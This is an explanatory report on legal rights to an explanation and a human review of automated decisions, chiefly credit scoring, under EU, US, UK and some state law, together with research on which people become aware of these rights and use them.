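# Who can use explanations and contest decisions made by AI systems

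## What rights do people have to an explanation and a challenge?

Lenders, insurers, landlords, employers and public authorities leave many decisions about people to software. An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes wholly or largely by itself. The software may be a simple scoring formula, like those lenders have used for decades, or a machine-learning model trained on millions of past cases. The decision subject is the person the decision is about. To contest a decision is to ask the decision-maker, a regulator or a court to review and change it.

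Rights to an explanation and a challenge are older than most of the software that now makes these decisions. The US Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970, and in 1976 it began to require lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. The EU first restricted purely automated decisions in a 1995 directive. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, kept and extended that restriction. Credit scoring is still where courts have worked out most of what these rights mean.

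A person applies for a personal loan on a bank's website. The bank buys a credit score from a scoring company, software compares the score with a cut-off, and a refusal appears on the screen. The applicant may then want four different things, and a law can grant one without the others.

| What the applicant may want | European Union | United States (federal law) |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the decision | The lender must report the refusal without delay and disclose any automated assessment | The lender must send a notice, normally within 30 days of a complete application |
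| Reasons | On request, free of charge, normally within a month | In the notice itself, or on request within 60 days |
| Review by a human | On request | No general right |
| Power to change the outcome | The reviewer can reverse the refusal but need not; regulators and courts can enforce the applicant's rights | The credit bureau must correct errors in its file; the lender need not look again |

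American lenders must write to every applicant they refuse, either giving reasons or offering to give them, so even people who know nothing about the law receive one or the other. In the EU, people get a fuller explanation and a human review only if they ask.

### The GDPR: Articles 13 to 15 and 22

The GDPR places its duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Four of its articles matter to the refused applicant.

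Under Articles 13 and 14, a controller that makes automated decisions with serious effects must tell people that it does so, give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", and describe the significance and likely consequences for them. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data directly from the person, and it requires the information at the time of collection. Article 14 applies when the data come from somewhere else, such as a credit bureau, and gives the controller at most a month. Most people see this information in a privacy policy, before the controller has made any decision about them.

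Article 15, the right of access, lets anyone ask a controller for a copy of their data and for the same "meaningful information" about automated decisions. The controller must answer free of charge within one month, but can extend this by two months for complex requests. The applicant can make this request after being refused, when there is a decision to explain.

Article 22 restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal effects or affect a person in a similarly significant way. A controller may take them only in three situations:

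- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it, with suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

Where the controller relies on a contract or on consent, the person can obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Under guidance that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the human reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The review does not oblige the bank to lend. An applicant whose challenge fails can complain to the national data protection authority or go to court.

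Do these articles together give people the right to an explanation of decisions made about them? The phrase "right to explanation" does not appear in any of them, but a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears in Recital 71, in the GDPR's non-binding preamble.

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining why it reached a particular decision. They argued that the GDPR guarantees only the first. Legislators had considered putting a right to explanation in the binding text but left it in a recital, which is not binding. The notices required by Articles 13 and 14 come before any decision, so they can only describe the system. Article 15 repeats their wording and refers to "envisaged" consequences,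 a term that also refers to the future. They therefore concluded that the GDPR creates a limited right to be informed.

Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that information is "meaningful" only if it helps a person do something with it, above all exercise the right to contest under Article 22. They also doubted the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a particular decision, because someone who knows how a system works and which data went into it can often work out why it produced a given result. An access request, unlike a privacy notice, can also come after the decision.

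The argument from legislative history is good for Article 22 but weaker for Article 15, whose binding text already contains the disputed words. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) eventually found the right to an explanation in Article 15.

### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

The first of two rulings concerned a conventional credit score. A German bank refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, based on a score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA for information about the data and the scoring and, according to TLT's *SCHUFA case*, a law firm's summary, also asked it to erase data. SCHUFA supplied the score and an outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which took no action. OQ then sued the state.

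SCHUFA argued that it only produced a probability that a person would repay, and that banks decided what to do with it. If the Court had accepted this, the applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank did not know how the score was produced and SCHUFA, which did know, would not have counted as making a decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU rejected the defence. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the score, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it protects people who have never invoked it, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*.

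SCHUFA also matters outside credit, because many organisations involve an employee between the software's output and the final decision. Under a literal reading of "solely", that involvement would take the decision outside Article 22. After SCHUFA, whether Article 22 applies depends on how strongly the employee relies on the output, but the Court set no threshold for "strongly". A lender that also considers income records and an interview can reasonably argue that it does not rely strongly on the score, and an applicant can hardly check whether that is true.

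### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what an explanation must contain

The law firm Arthur Cox points out in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that SCHUFA did not determine how much a person can learn under Article 15. The second ruling, which also concerned automated credit scoring, determined this. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to the CJEU's press release.

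An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The Vienna city administration was responsible for enforcing the decision but declined to do so because it thought the company had already provided enough information. CK went back to court, and the Vienna administrative court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how much information the company had to provide.

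In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU held that the person has a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the controller applied to their data to reach the result. The controller does not satisfy Article 15 by handing over an algorithm or a complex formula, or by describing every step in the calculation. It could instead tell the person how far a change in the data would have led to a different result, which computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation.

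The Court required that the explanation enable the person to understand the decision and challenge it, which is close to what Selbst and Powles had argued eight years before. But Wachter and her colleagues were right that the GDPR's protection is narrow, because the guarantee applies only to decisions that fall under Article 22.

A company can no longer withhold information just by claiming a trade secret. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company that claims secrecy must give the information to the authority or court, which examines it in private. The authority or court then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access and decides how much the person gets to see. National law cannot impose a general rule that denies access whenever a business secret is at stake.

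Both cases were slow. The German court referred its questions in October 2021 and received an answer in December 2023. The Vienna court waited from February 2022 to February 2025, after earlier Austrian proceedings, in a dispute over a phone contract worth €120 a year. Few people would pursue a case that long just for themselves. Later applicants who know about the rulings can rely on what OQ and CK won.

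### Newer EU rules on credit and high-risk AI

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in 2023, adds more specific rules for consumer loans to those in the GDPR. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026, and it covers most consumer credit up to €100,000. A lender that refuses an application must tell the consumer without delay. If the assessment was based on automated processing, the lender must also disclose that, the right to a human assessment and the procedure for contesting the refusal. The consumer can request a clear explanation, put their case and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision.

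The directive does not contain the word "solely", so a bank cannot avoid it by adding an employee at the end of the process. It also requires lenders to tell people about the right when they need it, which Article 22 does not. Each country implements the directive through its own legislation, so the practical details vary.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, applies to more than credit decisions. A person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must provide them. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions that a human takes on the basis of the system's output.

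It has narrow limits all the same:

- The system must be on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Creditworthiness, recruitment, worker management, public benefits, and life and health insurance are on the list. Car insurance, property valuation and ordinary tenant screening are not.
- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.
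- Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.
- It gives an explanation only. A person who wants a review or a reversal needs another law.

An old-fashioned scorecard with weights that people set by hand may not count as an AI system at all.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but shortly before then the EU postponed much of the Act. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval in June, and the changes took effect in July. The rules for listed high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027. The postponement covers the chapter that classifies those systems and sets the duties of the companies that build and use them. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the right formally already exists.

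It is doubtful that a refused applicant can use the Article 86 right to an explanation yet. A bank can argue that no system is legally "high-risk" until the classification rules apply. The applicant can reply that Article 86 refers to the list of high-risk systems itself, which is already in the Act. Even if the applicant is right, the bank may have little to hand over, because the system's supplier does not yet have to provide the documentation needed for a good explanation. In practice, the right is likely to remain weak until the end of 2027.

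### The Digital Omnibus

The rights in the GDPR may change. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Legislators dealt with the AI part first, which led to the postponement described above. The data part, which would amend the GDPR, is still under negotiation.

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the text is 179 pages long and that the file has drawn more than 1,000 amendments in the European Parliament. Negotiations can begin only when Parliament has its own position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February 2027. Rudl also reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text.

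The most important proposal on automated decisions was the Commission's rewrite of Article 22, which would have replaced the present wording with a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also have let a company treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even where a human could have made it. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights organisations, found that the Council appeared to have dropped the change from its first compromise text in February. In Parliament, the joint draft report of June largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier draft had proposed, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

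The right of access is at greater risk. Article 12 already lets a controller refuse "manifestly unfounded or excessive" requests or charge a fee for them. The Commission wanted to extend this to people who use access requests "for purposes other than the protection of their data", which could describe almost anyone who wants their file to contest a decision. According to a European Trade Union Institute study reported in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026), the Commission's proposal weakens the data rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights at work.

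The Council's draft of 22 June 2026, set out in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), replaced the Commission's test with one under which a request would be excessive if the controller can demonstrate "an abusive intention". The draft's examples sensibly include trying to provoke a refusal in order to claim compensation, and offering to drop the request in return for some benefit. Another example is a request made with the intention "to adversely affect a judicial procedure", which a company facing a lawsuit could try to stretch to cover an opponent who is simply collecting evidence.

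Cornelißen (2026) confirms in *Daten-Omnibus* that the October position would make it easier for companies to refuse unfounded or excessive access requests, but adds that the Council's announcement does not settle how much easier. An experienced lawyer can answer an accusation of abuse, but a person writing to a bank for the first time may take the refusal as final.

The June draft would also excuse some small businesses, such as a craftsman who keeps a few details about clients, from giving notice under Article 13. Controllers that make automated decisions covered by Article 22 could not use this exemption.

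### The United States: adverse action notices

US federal law treats a refusal the same way whether software or a loan officer makes it. Two statutes require the decision-maker to send an adverse action notice, and a single refusal often triggers both.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to lenders and covers both consumer and business credit. Under its Regulation B, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender makes a counteroffer and the applicant does not accept it, the lender has 90 days to send the notice. A notice to a consumer must state the action taken, the lender's name and address, the ban on discrimination and the federal agency that supervises the lender. It must also either give the specific reasons for the decision or offer to provide them. If the lender only offers them, the applicant has 60 days to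 ask and the lender has another 30 to reply.

The lender must give the principal reasons it actually relied on. Citing "internal standards" or saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. But the lender does not have to give much detail. The official commentary on Regulation B says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It also allows the lender to name a factor without explaining how it counted against the applicant, so the lender can cite "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

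The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers a wider group. Any lender, insurer, landlord or employer that takes adverse action based even partly on a consumer report, such as a credit file, must notify the person. The notice must include:

- the credit score, if one played a part, with its range and usually up to four factors that lowered it;
- the name and contact details of the credit bureau that supplied the report;
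- a statement that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it;
- the right to a free copy of the report within 60 days and the right to dispute errors in it.

A lender that approves a loan on materially worse terms because of a credit report generally has to send a notice as well. Loan applicants learn of the report only after the lender has acted. Besides sending a notice, employers must give the applicant or worker a copy of the report and a summary of rights before they act, which leaves some time to point out a mistake.

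The recipient of the notice can dispute errors in their file with the credit bureau, but has nothing to dispute if the file is accurate, even if their score is low. The bureau must investigate a dispute for free, normally within 30 days, or up to 45 if the person sends more information during that time. It must correct or delete anything that it finds inaccurate or cannot verify. The person can then apply for the loan again, but the lender does not have to reopen the first application.

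A credit applicant has five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act over discrimination or a defective notice, and can claim up to $10,000 in punitive damages in an individual case. But most federal courts have held that private individuals cannot sue under the Fair Credit Reporting Act over a missing notice, which leaves enforcement of that notice requirement to public agencies.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator in this field, addressed AI in two circulars. In 2022 it took the position that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it warned lenders against ticking the nearest box on the standard form when the real reason was something else, such as a detail of the applicant's shopping history. These circulars interpret the law and do not bind lenders by themselves. The Bureau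 can also withdraw them quickly, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. Withdrawing a circular does not remove the duty to give specific reasons, which comes from the statute and Regulation B.

### The United Kingdom, California and Colorado

The United Kingdom has relaxed the rule it inherited from the GDPR. Since February 2026, organisations there may make most solely automated decisions as long as they inform the person, offer human intervention and provide a way to contest the result. Stricter limits apply when the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health records.

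From January 2027, businesses in California that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those on lending, housing or employment, must give people advance notice and explain the decision on request. They must also offer either an opt-out or, in many cases, an appeal to a human. The state's privacy law exempts much of the data that federal credit reporting and financial privacy laws already cover, so someone refused a loan may gain little from it.

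In 2024, Colorado passed a law giving people the right to receive reasons for an adverse decision, correct wrong data, and appeal to a human where technically feasible. Lawmakers postponed its start date before it took effect.

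## What has to happen before a challenge changes a decision?

A right to contest a decision helps only the people who get as far as using it. Suppose that the bank refused the loan applicant because the credit file contained somebody else's unpaid debt. Before the refusal can change, the applicant has to:

1. learn that there has been a decision;
2. understand it, at least roughly;
3. see it as wrong;
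4. choose to act;
5. complete the process, with its forms, evidence and deadlines;
6. win.

Anyone who drops out before the challenge is finished is left with the wrong decision, however strong their case. The classic research on dropping out covers accidents, faulty purchases, lawsuits and applications for benefits. Hardly any of it covers automated decisions, so it is a better guide to where people drop out than to how many do.

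### Most people drop out early

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides the path from an injury to a dispute into three steps. In "naming", a person recognises that an experience has harmed them. In "blaming", they hold someone else responsible and believe something could be done about it. In "claiming", they ask that person or organisation for a remedy. A dispute begins when the other side refuses, offers less or stalls.

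Their main example was asbestosis, a lung disease. Shipyard workers who installed insulation expected trouble breathing after ten years on the job. They began to claim compensation only when they stopped taking this for granted and came to see it as an illness. Similarly, a loan applicant who takes a refusal as a fair judgement on their finances has no reason to look for a mistake.

Citing earlier surveys, Felstiner and colleagues reported that only a small fraction of injuries become disputes and that most of the others drop out early. They expected class and education to matter at these early steps. People who blame themselves, for instance, are less likely to complain. Better-off consumers reported more dissatisfaction with their purchases, which Felstiner and colleagues attributed to higher expectations rather than worse goods. If this explanation is right, people with more money and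 education will more often regard a bad decision as somebody's mistake. But the article proposed its framework without testing it.

The steps need not come in a fixed order either. In *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, Hammerslev and colleagues reviewed 572 articles that use or cite the framework and described a process in which people move back and forth between the steps, influenced by those they talk to. For example, an applicant may understand a refusal only after complaining to a friend who works in a bank.

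### Paperwork and practised opponents

People who decide to act still have to get through the process. Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014), in *Administrative Burden*, divided the costs of dealing with the state into three kinds. Learning costs come from finding out what exists and who qualifies. Compliance costs are the time, effort and money spent on forms, documents and appointments. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and feelings of powerlessness. Private lenders and insurers can impose the same costs on someone who contests a decision.

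A form that takes one person ten minutes can cause another a week of worry. Christensen, Aarøe and colleagues (2019), in *Human Capital and Administrative Burden*, argued that poverty, illness and old age make people more likely to need help from the state and less able to plan, concentrate and meet deadlines. Herd, Hoynes and colleagues (2023), in *Administrative Burden as a Mechanism of Inequality in Policy Implementation*, described administrative burdens as both a source and a consequence of inequality. This research therefore predicts that people with less income and education will give up halfway more often, even when they know they are right.

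Some economists have defended burdens as a useful filter, because people who put up with queues and forms may be those who value the result most. The evidence is mixed. Christensen and colleagues cite research on the closure of US Social Security offices, which reduced applications for disability benefits most among people with less education, relatively low incomes and moderately severe disabilities. They also cite evidence that the lowest earners among those eligible for a US tax credit for people on low incomes claim it less often. These studies are about applying for benefits, but contesting a refusal probably takes at least as much effort, since the person must also argue with an organisation that has already refused them.

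That organisation has usually faced challenges before. Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, distinguished "repeat players", such as insurers and finance companies, from "one-shotters", who rarely make or defend a legal claim. Repeat players write the contracts, keep the records, employ specialists and get to know the officials. They can lose a single case without much harm, and they can choose which cases to fight. A company that expects to lose can settle before a court makes a ruling that would help other claimants, and most one-shotters will take the money because they have no use for a precedent. OQ and CK were unusual in pursuing their cases to the CJEU.

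One-shotters' claims also tend to be either too large to risk losing or worth less than they cost to enforce, like CK's claim over a phone contract.

Galanter's argument implies that differences in income and education should matter less than the gap between individuals and organisations, because a rich applicant who contests a credit score for the first time is still a one-shotter. Personal advantages do matter among individuals. Galanter cites a study of injury claimants in which those who pressed their lawyers, gathered information and sought second opinions got better results, and these "active" clients tended to have higher social status. He called his essay speculative, and it is mainly about litigation. *A Classic at 25*, a later reassessment, argues that success in court explains relatively little of why the "haves" do well in life. For most people who are refused a loan, the outcome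 depends on what happens long before any court is involved.

### Obstacles that automation adds

Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. Most submitters assumed that people would contest an automated decision through the same complaints offices, regulators and courts as a human one. Universities and companies wrote most of the submissions, which are therefore better evidence of what institutions expect than of what decision subjects experience. But Lyons and colleagues also collected examples of obstacles at nearly every stage of a challenge.

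People may never learn of the decision. The AI Now Institute, a research group, reported that US states using algorithms had failed to notify people of decisions, explain the decisions adequately or tell people how to appeal. In the private sector, a job applicant screened out by software may receive no reply.

The decision may be impossible to check. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes how Houston's school district used a statistical model to rate teachers and, in some cases, to end their contracts. Twelve teachers and their union sued, arguing that they could not meaningfully challenge the results because the company behind the model kept its code and method secret.

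People may also trust an AI system too much to suspect a mistake. Lyons and colleagues take this point from legal scholarship and do not measure how common this trust is. If it is common, automation makes even well-educated people less likely to think a decision is wrong.

It can be hard to find anyone to complain to. A refusal on a screen may not include a name, and responsibility may lie with the organisation that uses the system, the company that built it or both. OQ faced this problem when the bank relied on a score that only SCHUFA could explain. A survey of 519 social media users by the researcher Sarah Myers West, summarised by Lyons and colleagues, shows how this discourages people. In the survey, 230 users had appealed against a platform's decision about their content and 245 had not. Some who did not appeal did not know how, and others expected no answer. Some who did appeal never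 received one. Both software and staff made these decisions, so the problem is not due to automation alone.

Human officials can also be biased and opaque, as Lyons and colleagues acknowledge, but public bodies have had decades to develop written criteria, training and decision panels to limit the harm they do.

### How modest gaps multiply

A wronged person's chance of getting a remedy is the product of the chances at each stage. The figures in the following table are invented, and each is the chance that someone who reaches a stage gets through it. The table combines understanding a decision and seeing it as wrong into one stage.

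| Stage | Better-placed group | Worse-placed group |
|---|---|---|
| Learning of the decision | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Understanding it and seeing it as wrong | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Choosing to act | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Completing the process | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Winning | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| **Remedies per 1,000 wronged people** | **91** | **27** |

The better-placed group is at most one and a half times as likely to get through any single stage, but it ends up with more than three times as many remedies. Even in that group, nine out of ten wronged people get no remedy.

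The example also shows why help at the end of the process has a limited effect. If the worse-placed group completed the process and won as often as the better-placed group, it would still obtain only 43 remedies per 1,000. If a reform instead enabled everyone who starts the process to finish it, the better-placed group would gain 23 remedies per 1,000 and the worse-placed group 18. Felstiner and colleagues suspected that free legal services and small claims courts mainly help people who have already recognised a wrong and decided to pursue it, and so might increase inequality. In this example, the difference between the groups grows but the ratio falls from 3.4 to 2.5, so whether inequality has grown depends on how one measures it.

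In practice, each stage also affects who reaches the next one. If one group is less able to challenge decisions and only its most determined members appeal, they may win as often as people in the other group. Equal success rates among people who appeal are therefore poor evidence that both groups have an equal chance of a remedy.

### Why counting disputes can mislead

The use rate is the share of people with grounds to contest a decision who do so. Most statistics instead count disputes per person in the population, which can rank groups in the opposite order. Here is another invented example, with 10,000 people in each group. It assumes that only people with a real error file a dispute.

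| | Group with more errors | Group with fewer errors |
|---|---|---|
| People with a wrong decision | 1,500 (15%) | 500 (5%) |
| Use rate | 10% | 20% |
| Disputes | 150 (1.5% of the group) | 100 (1.0% of the group) |
| Errors that nobody contests | 1,350 | 400 |

The group with more errors files 50% more disputes per head but disputes half as large a share of its errors. Someone who saw only the number of disputes might conclude that this group was better at using its rights. Likewise, a large number of credit disputes from a poor neighbourhood could mean that its residents are assertive or that their files contain many errors.

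Helland and Klerman (2024), in *Contingent Fees and Access to Justice*, studied injury and property damage claims in New York City from 2003 to 2013. The richest quarter of zip codes had about 40% fewer claims per resident than the poorest quarter. Accounting for traffic injuries generally weakened the link between income and claims by half or more, which suggests that people in poorer areas claim more partly because they suffer more injuries. Helland and Klerman warn that their accident data are weak and that the claimants in a poor zip code may not be its poor residents.

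Burstin, Johnson and colleagues (1993), in *Do the Poor Sue More?*, instead compared 51 patients who had filed malpractice claims after treatment in New York hospitals in 1984 with similarly injured patients who had not. The odds that a poor patient had claimed were about a fifth of those for other patients, but with so few claimants, the data are compatible with anything from a thirtieth to four-fifths. The two studies do not settle whether poor New Yorkers claim more or less often when someone wrongs them, partly because they cover different periods and kinds of claim, and only the 1993 study was designed to address that question.

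Measuring a use rate directly takes a lot of work. *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and Brennan, 1991) drew on a review of about 30,000 New York patients' records, which identified 280 people injured by negligent care. Eight of them had filed a claim. With the sample weighted to represent the state, the use rate was about 1.5%. Dividing all claims in the state by all negligent injuries would have given 13%, but most claims in the sample concerned events that the reviewers had not judged negligent. Dividing disputes by errors can therefore greatly exaggerate the use rate, because people without good grounds also file claims.

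To do the same for automated decisions, a researcher would need:

- a random sample of decisions, including those that nobody contested;
- an independent check of which ones were wrong;
- a record of who contested them and what happened;
- the income and education of the people concerned.

Such data are rare. Checking thousands of decisions is expensive, and the organisation that holds the files has little reason to look for its own mistakes. It also may not know how much education its customers have. Surveys miss people who do not realise that a decision was wrong, and asking them about possible errors may prompt them to notice one. It can also be unclear what counts as an error. A credit score may be calculated correctly from accurate data and still greatly underestimate how likely a careful borrower is to repay.

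The closest available measure of how often people challenge decisions comes from US unemployment insurance. *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025) describes an audit programme that re-examines at least 450 randomly chosen refusals a year in each state, with new interviews and evidence. Over ten years, it found that between 9% and 19% of refusals were improper. The Department of Labor also calculates an adjusted rate, which leaves out wrong refusals that the agency or an appeal had already corrected. The difference between the two rates is the share of refusals that were wrong but had been corrected by the time of the audit. This doesn't show how often people appeal, because it includes errors that the agency corrected unprompted and leaves out appeals that failed or came later. The audit also covers agency refusals in general, not automated ones specifically.

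### People with more at stake

Need can also push people to act. A few hundred dollars matters more to a poor household than to a rich one. Consistent with this, Helland and Klerman found that residents of poorer areas brought many more small claims, but the difference almost disappeared for recoveries above $100,000.

The seriousness of the harm also affects whether people challenge a decision. Sloan and Hsieh's *Injury, Liability, and the Decision to File a Medical Malpractice Claim* studied Florida families who had suffered a stillbirth, an infant's death or a permanent birth injury. It found that families were much more likely to file a claim when the injury was more serious, or when independent doctors thought the physician had been negligent. A person who loses their only income may therefore be more likely to challenge the decision than a well-educated person whose credit card application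 is rejected.

High stakes do not remove the other obstacles, though. *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado* (Studdert et al., 2000) found that 97% of patients injured by negligent care did not sue. Those who did not sue were more likely to have only a minor disability, but also more likely to be old or to rely on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes.

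Stakes mainly affect whether people choose to act. They do not help someone who never learns of a decision or does not see that it is wrong. For the two groups in the first invented example to obtain the same number of remedies, 67% of the worse-placed group would have to act at that stage, compared with 30% of the better-placed group.

The New York claimants also had lawyers who worked for a share of the winnings, so the claimants could sue without paying fees in advance. Most people refused by software don't have this help. A lawyer has little reason to take a case over a wrongly refused phone contract on those terms, because even a successful challenge may produce no money to share.

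## Who in Europe knows about these rights and uses them?

People who have never heard of their rights to an explanation and a human review are unlikely to ask for either. Most evidence on awareness comes from opinion surveys, which rarely specify the kind of automated decision, so respondents may be thinking of anything from a credit score to a social media feed.

### The least known of six rights

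The European Commission's *The General Data Protection Regulation* (2019), also called Special Eurobarometer 487a, is a survey of 27,524 people in the 28 countries then in the EU. In March 2019, ten months after the GDPR began to apply, interviewers asked them whether they had heard of each of six rights and whether they had used it. The last column below gives the users of each right as a share of everyone who had heard of it.

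| Right | Had heard of it | Had used it | Users among those who had heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| See one's data | 65% | 18% | 28% |
| Correct wrong data | 61% | 16% | 26% |
| Object to direct marketing | 59% | 24% | 41% |
| Have data deleted | 57% | 13% | 23% |
| Move data to another provider | 50% | 13% | 26% |
| Have a say when decisions are automated | 41% | 8% | 20% |

The right to have a say in automated decisions came last on every measure. 31% of respondents had heard of all six rights, and 27% had heard of none.

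Two-thirds of respondents had heard of the GDPR, but only 36% said they knew what it was. That share was 53% among people who had stayed in education until at least the age of 20. While 57% had heard that their country had a data protection authority, only 20% knew which body it was.

Companies usually disclose in their privacy policies that they make automated decisions, but only 13% of internet users said they read these policies in full, and 37% said they did not read them at all. Most of those who skipped or skimmed them found them too long.

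### Education matters more than trouble paying bills

Rughiniș, Rughiniș and colleagues (2021), in *From Social Netizens to Data Citizens*, reanalysed the same interviews to find out who knew most. They scored each person from 0 to 12, giving no points for each right the person had never heard of, one for each they had only heard of and two for each they had used. They then estimated how well each characteristic predicted the score, holding the others constant.

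The table shows some of their standardised coefficients. A coefficient of 0.2 means that when the characteristic rises by one standard deviation, the score rises by 0.2 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ. The second column of figures also accounts for how people use the internet.

| Characteristic | Personal characteristics only | With internet habits added |
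|---|---|---|
| Left education at 20 or later | 0.330 | 0.196 |
| Left education at 16 to 19 | 0.212 | 0.151 |
| Aged 25 to 39 | 0.173 | 0.036 |
| Aged 40 to 54 | 0.143 | 0.044 |
| More difficulty paying bills | −0.075 | −0.040 |
| Larger community | 0.042 | 0.016 |
| More frequent internet use | not included | 0.235 |

The education figures are relative to people who left school by 15, and the age figures are relative to people aged 55 and over. Education was the strongest predictor in the first model. Much of the age difference disappeared once the model included internet habits, but a large part of the education difference remained. Even the fuller model explained only 24% of the variation in scores, so many people knew much more or less than their education would suggest.

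Occupation mattered too. In a model that used occupation instead of education, the coefficient was 0.186 for managers and 0.036 for manual workers, both compared with retired people. Rughiniș and colleagues could not include both factors at once because they overlapped too much, so the results cannot separate what people learn at school from what they learn at work. Some managers probably know the GDPR because their employer has to comply with it. *SoK* (Kwon, Corren and colleagues, 2023), a review of 201 studies, news articles and other sources, cites a survey in which about 91% of European companies had trained staff on the GDPR at least once.

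Rughiniș and colleagues also sorted respondents into four groups by internet use and knowledge of the GDPR. The third column below shows each group's average score, from 0 to 2, for the right to have a say in automated decisions. The last two columns show how people with the least and the most education divided among the groups.

| Group | Share of everyone | Score for automated decisions | Left education by 15 | Left education at 20 or later |
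|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Off-line citizens": little internet use, low awareness | 22% | 0.02 | 58% | 9% |
| "Social netizens": heavy social network use, low awareness | 32% | 0.24 | 19% | 30% |
| "Web citizens": average internet use, few social networks, above-average awareness | 17% | 0.68 | 16% | 20% |
| "Data citizens": heavy internet use, high awareness | 29% | 1.00 | 8% | 41% |

Using the internet often is not enough to make people aware of the right. Nearly all social netizens used the internet every day, but their average of 0.24 means that at most about a quarter of them had heard of the right. Half of all respondents aged 15 to 24 were social netizens. At least half of the data citizens had heard of the right. The data citizens included 54% of managers, 27% of manual workers and 22% of unemployed people.

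These figures allow a rough estimate of how knowledge of this right varies with education. If everyone scored the average for their group, people who left education at 20 or later would average about 0.6 out of 2, and people who left by 15 about 0.2. The real difference is probably larger, because better-educated people are likely to know more than others in the same group. Researchers can calculate the exact figures from the survey data held at GESIS, a German social science archive.

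Income and education therefore need separate treatment. The results suggest that a graduate who struggles to pay the bills is more likely to know about these rights than a financially comfortable person who left school at 15. But they do not show that income is unimportant, for two reasons:

- Difficulty paying bills is a poor measure of income. A frugal pensioner may have none, while a well-paid couple with a large mortgage may have a lot.
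- Most Europeans say they almost never have this difficulty. A characteristic that varies so little can have a small coefficient even if the few people in constant trouble know much less than everyone else.

The score also combines knowledge with use. Someone who has heard of all six rights but used none gets the same score as someone who has used three and never heard of the others. Money may matter more when using a right means taking time off work or paying for advice, but a score based mostly on awareness would barely reflect that.

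### What later surveys add

Awareness of the GDPR has changed little since 2019. The European Commission's *Justice, Rights and Values* (2024) reports interviews with 26,346 people in the 27 EU countries in March and April 2024. Of these, 72% had heard of the GDPR and 40% knew what it was, slightly more than in 2019, when the UK was still included. Awareness was five percentage points lower than in a similar survey in 2021, but the Commission advises caution about the trend because the 2021 survey took place during the pandemic and used online questionnaires in many countries.

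The differences between groups also remain.

| Group | Had heard of the GDPR | Had heard of a national data protection authority |
|---|---|---|
| Left education by 15 | 54% | 48% |
| Left education at 16 to 19 | 69% | 65% |
| Left education at 20 or later | 83% | 78% |
| Trouble paying bills most of the time | 61% | 59% |
| Trouble from time to time | 67% | 64% |
| Almost never or never | 74% | 70% |
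| See themselves as working class | 61% | 57% |
| See themselves as middle class | 74% | 71% |
| See themselves as upper middle class | 87% | 83% |

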